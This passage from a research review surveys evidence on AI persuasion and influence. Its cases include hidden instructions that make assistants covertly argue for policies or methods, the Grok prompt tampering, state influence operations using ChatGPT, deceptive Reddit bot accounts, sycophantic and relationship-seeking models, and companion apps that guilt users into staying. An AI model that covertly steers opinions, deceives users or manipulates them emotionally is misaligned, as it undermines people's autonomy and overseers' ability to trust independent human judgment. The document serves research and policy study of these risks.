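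| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about UBI | 54 words | 212 words |
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Right after the conversation |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero on the three questions combined, and the 1-point shift in support for the payment could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during that period detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

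### How much exposure explains

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised that share to 60 percent by the end, but the assistant still mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

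The 0.034 figure is an average over the whole group, including the 40 percent who never encountered UBI. If the instruction had no effect on those people, then

0.034 = 0.60 × (effect per exposed person) + 0.40 × 0,

so the effect per exposed person was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, since the instruction might have influenced how the assistant discussed taxes or welfare even when it did not name UBI.

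Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation that counted only people to whom the assistant had argued its assigned side, since some mentions of UBI were neutral or hedged. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 per person, slightly less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

Low exposure is therefore only a small part of the explanation. Even if everyone had encountered UBI and responded in the same way, the open conversation would still have been about six times as effective. More exposure also didn't seem to help. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to estimate how many openings the assistant would get. The third of the group with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

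One likely reason is that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument full of facts. Another is that the effect had time to fade. Among people who had an opening for a conversation about UBI within a day of the final survey, the average shift was 0.099, about three times the whole group's. The researchers did not assign people to this subgroup at random, so the difference may have other causes. Still, if both effects fade, comparing the covert effect with that of the open conversation is somewhat unfair. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have remained.

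An earlier test on the same service suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. For about a week, the assistant had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. Relative to the balanced instruction, the one-sided one shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and by 0.10 three weeks later. Nine weeks after the test, the effect was too small to detect. A hidden aim can evidently influence people who discuss the subject at length, but few people do so in ordinary use.

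### Limits of the experiment

The experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than normal in some ways. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and added features that brought up economics. People's opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate should be harder to change than their opinions on UBI, and those subjects would come up less often. Only 0.04 percent of conversations on the service were about abortion, and 0.3 percent were about immigration.

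In other ways, a determined company could do more. The assistant could make only one brief remark per conversation. Its influence came entirely from an instruction, not from training, so unlike the chatbots trained on simulated feedback, it could not learn which users were easiest to sway. Participants had used it for only four weeks before the experiment began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The result is good evidence about a cautious attempt to promote one policy, but much weaker evidence about an assistant that people have confided in for years, or one whose developers have trained it to change minds.

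More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to say the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers. But neither the covert group's trust in the service nor the number of messages they sent fell measurably, so the commercial loss might be small, at least over eight weeks.

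### The sceptical case from elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside research and argues that if AI were better than the best human persuaders, political campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be using it successfully. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli would have expected effective AI messaging to produce a late swing to the Republicans, but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

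This is weak evidence about conversational AI. An advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, even if AI made it. Election results also reflect many influences at once. If the polls had missed a one-point shift to the Republicans caused by AI and a five-point shift to the Democrats caused by other things, they would have been wrong by the same four points.

In a more relevant example from Tadepalli, a campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At the same rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get about 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. The other 98,300 people would never read an argument. Even if everyone who replied were as easy to persuade as the people in the open UBI conversation, a shift of 21 percentage points would change only about 360 votes.

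In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch roughly estimates that AI's overall ability to influence people lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. That ability includes much more than debating, such as building relationships and attracting attention.

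But Linch also describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, without paying the people who read their posts. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They used false identities, in one case that of a rape victim. AI can therefore persuade people outside the laboratory who don't know they are taking part in a study. However, members of this forum post their opinions in order to hear arguments against them, so getting their attention was not a problem.

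### Small shifts and close votes

A small average effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose 49.6 percent of voters support a ballot measure and 50.4 percent oppose it. If every voter used an assistant that raised support by one percentage point, the measure would pass 50.6 to 49.4. If only a quarter of voters used it, support would rise to 49.85 percent and the measure would fail. A company could decide a vote this way only if the vote was very close and a large share of voters used its assistant.

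Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. They compare the covert effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate, which is also small. Campaigns still consider advertisements worth buying, and giving an existing assistant an instruction costs almost nothing. Unlike an advertisement, the instruction might also go unopposed, because the other side wouldn't know about it.

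The sceptics' point about attention applies less to people who choose to ask an assistant about politics. Few users do this. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. But 0.01 percent of a billion conversations would still be 100,000 conversations with such a request.

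Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be unusually engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That seems right for someone who wants to argue about the president, but less likely for someone who has never heard of the candidates for a local judgeship and asks which one to choose. The second user has asked for the assistant's opinion, so the assistant wouldn't need to work it into a conversation about something else.

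Some operators also have little need to be subtle. A company that depends on subscriptions has reason to fear a scandal, but a government that controls the only available assistant may not. A campaign that wants to influence a single vote may not care whether people use its chatbot afterwards. Such operators could argue openly and at length, which worked far better in the experiment. They would still need people to stay and listen, and the replies to the campaign texts suggest that few would choose to.

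### Grok's claims about South Africa

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. An AFP story on SpaceDaily describes a similar reply to someone who asked how often the television company HBO had changed its name.

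xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. An employee had made the change, as Newsday reported. The company said this person had bypassed its review process, and it promised additional checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

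The case shows how easily someone who controls an assistant can get a message to its users. The covert UBI instruction took eight weeks to reach 60 percent of its group, partly because it could take effect only when a conversation offered a suitable opening. After a single edit, Grok made a political claim without any such opening, to people who had asked about baseball. But users noticed almost immediately, and the episode lasted only a few hours. When one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to bring the subject up.

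Nobody appears to have measured whether the replies changed anyone's opinion, so the episode is evidence about reach and detection, not about persuasion. It may also make detection look easier than it is. Users could easily notice a long passage about South Africa in an answer about HBO, but a slight bias in answers to questions about South Africa would have been harder to notice.

### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

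Sceptics also point to the limited spread of foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI rates these on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Tadepalli notes that none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2. A Chinese campaign against American data centers that OpenAI reported in June 2026 scored 1, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*.

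OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 8, 2026) described two campaigns that had gone further. OpenAI rated the Russian one Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Tadepalli's article appeared in November but relied on the ratings in the first report, so its description of such campaigns as "hilariously" ineffective was already out of date.

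The Russian operators ran a supposed research center in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the claims reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

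The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The operators used the same AI for the articles and the comments, but they reached a large audience only when editors published their work.

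When OpenAI released its first report, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said in an interview on LAist that AI helps such groups write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. The 2026 campaigns solved it mostly with traditional methods, such as a front organization and false identities. OpenAI said the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

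The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior rather than to produce campaign material. Because the reports were for a superior, some claims of success may be exaggerated. Both campaigns show that AI can assist a campaign that reaches the public, but neither relied on chatbots talking with the people it wanted to influence. They therefore don't test whether conversations that persuade people in experiments would also do so in everyday use. A high Breakout rating doesn't show that either, because a claim can spread widely without changing many opinions.

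### Evidence that could settle the dispute

AISI has said that there is little evidence so far of people using AI for malicious persuasion at scale, and that this may change. We would expect little evidence if the effect were small, or if it were moderate and nobody had looked for it in the right way. A one-point shift among the users of one assistant would be hard to distinguish from opinion changes with other causes.

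Velez and colleagues recommend measuring both how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use and how well it persuades them. They also suggest independent audits that repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. An audit could uncover an attempt at covert persuasion, but it would not show the effect on users.

To measure persuasion in everyday use, researchers would need a large experiment on an established assistant, with users who chose it themselves and weren't paid to talk to it. Developers already run A/B tests of their updates. If the two versions being tested discussed an issue differently, researchers could survey both groups of users before a vote and again some weeks later. They would also need anonymized records of how often the issue came up, to tell whether a small effect came from weak arguments or from users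 rarely discussing it.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the UBI experiment. In that experiment, 2,566 people answered the final survey, and the estimate for support of the monthly payment had a standard error of 1.36 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point shift, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.36 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, they would need roughly 15 times as many people, or about 37,000.

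If the study found a shift of a point or more that lasted until people voted, that would support those who expect AI to move public opinion. If it ruled out a shift of even a quarter of a point, which would take an even larger sample, Simon and Tadepalli would be right about assistants that lean as much as the ones tested.

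## Deference to AI advice and attachment to AI companions

The assistant that secretly argued about universal basic income had few opportunities to do so, because its users seldom raised a suitable subject. An assistant that helps with work has many more chances to influence its users, since almost every task involves choices about how to do it. Users may accept its suggestions without thinking of them as opinions. People who talk to an AI companion every evening may also come to rely on it, even if it never argues for anything.

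### Deference, persuasion and justified trust

Deference means adopting an adviser's view without weighing it independently. For example, an analyst might ask an AI system which of two statistical methods to use, then defer by using the recommended method just because the system recommended it. The system has persuaded the analyst if the analyst instead compares its reasons with those for the other method and finds them better. Observers may find it hard to tell deference from persuasion, because the analyst agrees with the system either way.

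Deference is often sensible. Few patients can check a diagnosis, and most do better by accepting a good doctor's judgment than by diagnosing themselves. Trust in an adviser is justified if there is good reason to think that the adviser is more likely to be right about the question than the person being advised, and has no aim that conflicts with that person's.

People can also trust an adviser too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they often overrode its confident predictions.

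Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether their trust is justified. In the emotional situations Sabour and colleagues tested, participants called the assistant with only a hidden aim helpful 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.2 percent for the honest one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

Researchers usually study reliance on questions that have a known answer. They count accepting wrong advice as too much reliance and rejecting right advice as too little. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, instead examined choices with more than one defensible answer. An adviser's accuracy can't justify deferring to it on such choices, because the decision depends on the decision-maker's assumptions and values.

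### The analysts' trial

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the research, states that people often assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The company tested this assumption in a randomized trial, published in October 2026, with 50 professional analysts who estimate cause and effect from data.

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The board wanted an increase of about 3 to 4 percent but had not said how to measure productivity.

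The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to settle four questions of method. For each analyst and each question, a virtual coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. A hidden instruction told the agent to raise that option and make the best honest case for it. The agent could not invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted the option.

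A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each question.

| Question | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
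| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

Overall, analysts chose the option the agent favored 86 percent of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched the coin flip about 50 percent of the time.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favored it (86 percent) and when the agent favored the alternative (14 percent). The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 83. If nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip decided about 72 percent of the choices. Analysts would have made the other 28 percent the same way regardless, and the agent happened to favor their choice in half of those, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86 percent.

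Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from deferring to the agent. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts later switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of the four choices.

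A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent would favor, and here the agent's influence was weaker. Of the analysts whose agent favored extending the service, 54 percent recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent of those whose agent opposed it. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

By that stage, the recommendation largely depended on whether the estimate was above or below the board's threshold. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favored for those choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can therefore influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even if its advice about the conclusion has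 little effect.

### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

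The analysts' confidence also did not reveal the agent's influence. Those who had followed it on all four questions rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and the others at 73. None suspected that the experimenters had chosen the agent's position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The other analysts may have known that the agent influenced them, despite the 15 percent figure. An analyst explaining why they measured yield per hectare would naturally give a reason, and might not think to add where it came from. But their explanations would mislead a manager who used them to judge how independently the analysts had worked.

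Similar findings predate AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The listed prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted being influenced, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgment.

It is unclear how much of the effect in the analysts' trial came from persuasion and how much from deference. The agent gave honest reasons, and many analysts evidently remembered them. But it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 39 percent of the questions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who worked out the case for both sides would probably agree with a coin flip much less than 86 percent of the time.

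### Limits of the trial and benefits of the agent

The trial was small and used one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years of analysis experience. Unlike ordinary agents, the agent was also instructed to argue for one side. The trial did not compare the agent with a human colleague, who might have had just as much influence by speaking first.

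Anthropic registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance is supposed to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that gives them the result they want. Late registration is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 72 points, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

The agent may also have improved the analysts' work. Another 11 analysts completed the task without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method or programming, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. But these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. The group was also so small that one more or one fewer analyst making serious errors would change its error rate by nine percentage points.

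An analyst has good reason to use the agent if it prevents serious errors, because an invalid estimate is usually worse than a valid one that reflects someone else's preferences. The agent's influence matters more when an organization needs an independent judgment, or when many people consult the same model.

### Human oversight

Organizations often require a person to approve an AI system's work and treat the approval as evidence of independent judgment. The analysts' trial suggests this evidence can be weak. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't notice the agent's influence, because either option would pass review.

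Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found a related problem in research on how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. They suggest that an earlier method seemed to work partly because evaluators answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

For example, suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. A model gets 80 right, and 12 of its 20 mistakes are on questions the evaluator can answer. The evaluator corrects those 12, raising the total to 92. If a later model makes only five mistakes, all on the other 40 questions, the evaluator corrects none of them. The total is now 95, but the evaluator's approval does nothing to improve it.

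Expertise may help people more with finding errors than with resisting an AI's preference for one valid method over another. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the task and checked the agent's work, so they finished less of it.

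In the analysts' trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial's fifty participants were too few to rule out a modest benefit of expertise. But checking an agent's work does not by itself reveal the option the agent left out.

### False consensus

When several experts work separately and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence for it, but much weaker evidence if they all took advice from the same model. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that an agent with no assigned preferences still chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If it had chosen by coin flip, any particular set of five would have come up about 3 percent of the time.

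Suppose 100 teams analyzed the cooperative's data with agents that all favored the same four methods. At the rates found in the trial, and if the four choices were independent, the share of teams using all four methods would be

0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.55.

If the teams had split evenly and independently on each question, only about 6 percent would have used that combination. A reader could easily mistake the agreement of 55 teams for strong support, when one model's preferences caused most of it. The real figure might be lower, because an ordinary agent may not argue as hard for its preferred methods.

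This could also affect AI safety research. Researchers who evaluate a model with help from that model or a similar one may agree with each other because they share its assumptions, so even careful work by each of them could fail to provide an independent check.

According to IT之家, the researchers suggest two remedies: an agent could present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough, since many analysts gave up views they had already stated. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) recommends giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

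### Why people argue back less with AI

People may also resist an AI system's opinions less than a person's, because they see no point in arguing with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to another person and others believed they were talking to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

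Participants who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people have less reason to defend their views when they don't expect to change the other side's mind.

Because the same kind of model wrote the replies in both groups, better arguments can't explain the difference. Most experiments comparing AI with human persuaders hid from participants which one they were talking to, so those experiments may have missed this effect. But the exercise question has low stakes, and people might argue harder about politics or their health.

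### Writing assistants

A writing assistant suggests words that the user will present as their own. Suppose a user begins a comment on a new rail line with "The main effect will be", and autocomplete repeatedly suggests "higher taxes" instead of "shorter journeys". The user may accept the suggestion to save time and then build the rest of the comment around it.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that biased writing assistants can change users' attitudes without the users noticing. This is perhaps because users come to believe what they have written, or because the suggestions lead them to think more about one side of the issue than the other. Neither effect requires the assistant to address users or argue with them.

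### Spoken conversations

Frantzi and colleagues tested whether a model would change people's opinions in spoken conversation without being told to persuade them. They asked 616 people in the UK how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

The researchers told some versions of the model to maintain one of the two positions if it was tenable, and gave others no position. A second AI model classified the conversations, and its classifications matched a human coder's about 92 percent of the time.

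| Model's assigned position | Shift in opinion compared with control | Model introduced evidence | Model addressed the user's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 0.37 toward "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Too far | 0.38 toward "too far" | 88% | 52% |

Even without an assigned position, the model moved people toward "not far enough", and it was more persuasive when it argued for that side. When it argued for "too far", it changed the subject more often and addressed the reasons given by only about a quarter of the people who disagreed. Yet participants found its arguments about equally persuasive under all three instructions.

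The model flattered or accommodated users in most conversations, including 98 percent of those in which it had no assigned position. This sycophancy was not associated with changes in opinion, but users who received it felt the model agreed with them more, and they enjoyed the conversation more. These findings are tentative because the researchers did not vary sycophancy at random and few conversations lacked it.

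The study used only one topic and one model, which has since been retired. The difference between the two sides may come partly from the topic, since good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought was more socially acceptable. Still, the result for the model with no position suggests that a model's default preference can influence users even when nobody intends it to.

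### How attachment forms

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer continuing personal conversation with an AI character, but people also use ordinary assistants for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that third had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

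Several features can encourage attachment. A system can express warmth through humor, apparent emotion and interest in the user. If it remembers earlier conversations, it can ask how a job interview went. It is also available at any hour, and the user doesn't have to look after it in return.

These features can be helpful, especially to someone who has nobody else to talk to. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and make them more sycophantic, in a *Nature* paper cited by *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

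### A month with relationship-seeking models

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and AISI, tested the effects of warmth over a month. They first identified a pattern of activity inside Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that made it behave as though it wanted a relationship with the user. They then added different amounts of this pattern while the model wrote its replies:

new activity = h + λv.

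Here, h is the model's normal internal activity, v is the pattern, and λ sets the pattern's strength. A positive λ made the model warmer and more personal, a negative λ made it colder and more formal, and zero left it unchanged. The researchers created five versions, with λ ranging from −1 to 1.

The 2,028 adults from the survey talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal or political topics and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later.

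This table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month.

| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, possibly chance |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
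| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

People relied slightly more on the warmer models even though they did not find them more helpful. They also became more attached to moderately warm versions than to the warmest ones, so making a companion more affectionate would not necessarily increase attachment.

People rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over time, people also felt sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the warmer models, and felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", in which people enjoy something less but still want it. People who had used the warmer models also expressed more interest in future AI companionship.

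These results add to the concerns about training on user approval. People who rate a model after one conversation overestimate how much they will enjoy its warmth a month later, so training on their ratings could make models warmer than users would prefer in the long run. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones generally did more to build relationships with users.

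Personal conversations increased reliance more than warmth did. In the first week, people who discussed personal topics scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the difference was 10.1 points. Yet they rated their conversations 4.3 points less helpful on average. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, though a month may be too short for an effect to appear.

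Four weeks of use brought no discernible improvement in psychological and social health. The increase in sadness is less clear evidence of harm, because it came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people can miss something that was good for them. The comparison models were also unusually cold, so the differences in the table overstate how much warmth adds to an ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned participants to models and set how long they used them, and people who seek out a companion may respond more strongly.

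### Companions that resist goodbyes

A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to make leaving difficult. The imaginary companion that pleaded with its user at bedtime has real counterparts. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six companion apps, using GPT to play the user. After the app's fourth reply, the simulated user said goodbye, for example with "I think I'll log off now." The study collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app.

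Two people read the responses and identified six kinds of manipulation. In one, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it. In another, it pressured the user with questions that seemed to demand an answer. Some companions continued as if the user had not said goodbye.

A model wrote the users' messages, so this test shows how the apps behave but not how people react. It also doesn't show why the apps behave this way, because a sentence such as "I'll miss you" can be an ordinary part of a character the user chose.

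### Loneliness and well-being

AI companions could reduce loneliness by giving people someone to talk to, or increase it by taking time away from friends and family. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no clear effect in either direction. Participants in this randomized trial either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks.

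According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence against companions being addictive for most people, though it doesn't rule out strong attachment in a few.

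People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with others. The researchers did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so other differences between participants may explain why these people reported larger effects. The trial could also have missed small effects. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but would probably miss a difference of 0.2.

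*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* suggests a possible explanation, which is that people who get used to an agreeable AI may find that human company takes more effort.

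But nobody randomly assigned the Character.AI users to keep using their companions. Someone who loses a partner or moves to a new city may see fewer people, feel worse, and talk to a companion more as a result. Of the 1,182 people who began the study, only 439 answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

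Kirk and colleagues also cite research linking conversations with AI to better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Some of this research concerns students who used a chatbot built on GPT-3. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that about 90 percent of the wider group of users were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. A trial of the general population could miss benefits that occur mainly among lonely people.

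A chatbot's purpose may also matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes Flourish, an app for students whose chatbot, Sunnie, holds brief conversations and then directs users to short well-being exercises. Any benefit from such an app could come partly from the exercises, so it would not show that longer conversations with a companion are good for people.

### Vulnerable users

Some users have reported distress when an outage or update separated them from an AI companion. The deaths of some young users have led to lawsuits, as Kirk and colleagues note, and to changes in the safeguards on these products. Courts have to examine the user's conversations with the chatbot and what else was happening in the user's life, because a lawsuit does not prove that the chatbot caused the death.

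Trials like those described above can't show how often such cases occur. If a companion caused severe harm to one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82 percent chance of including no such case. At the same rate, 10,000 of 100 million users would be severely harmed. Researchers would face the same problem with rare benefits, since a companion that helped one user in 10,000 through a crisis would also have no visible effect on a trial's average.

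## Limits on influence set by developers and lawmakers

Developers and lawmakers have set limits on AI influence without knowing how often it causes serious harm. Some developers publish rules for how their assistants should treat users, and some test whether a model can manipulate people in dangerous ways. Lawmakers have banned certain techniques and begun to regulate companion chatbots. These limits protect users only if someone can tell when an assistant has crossed them.

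### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its GPT models should behave. Its October 29, 2026 version groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes the model being truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

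OpenAI wants GPT to consider what users would want if they thought more carefully, but not to decide for them. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

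日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) gives another example, in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI considers it wrong to place the order immediately, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user wants to wait before deciding.

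The same article describes rules about reliance. If users want to learn a skill but ask GPT to do the work, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose, without giving an unwanted lecture. GPT should also encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals, and it should not replace human relationships.

OpenAI gives each of its rules one of five levels of authority. Nothing said in a conversation can override a "root" rule. A user can switch off a "user" rule by explicit instruction, and a clear enough context can override a "guideline" without one. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible to be guidelines, to avoid being overprotective.

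In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI also promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these "red line" principles did not change in 2026.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

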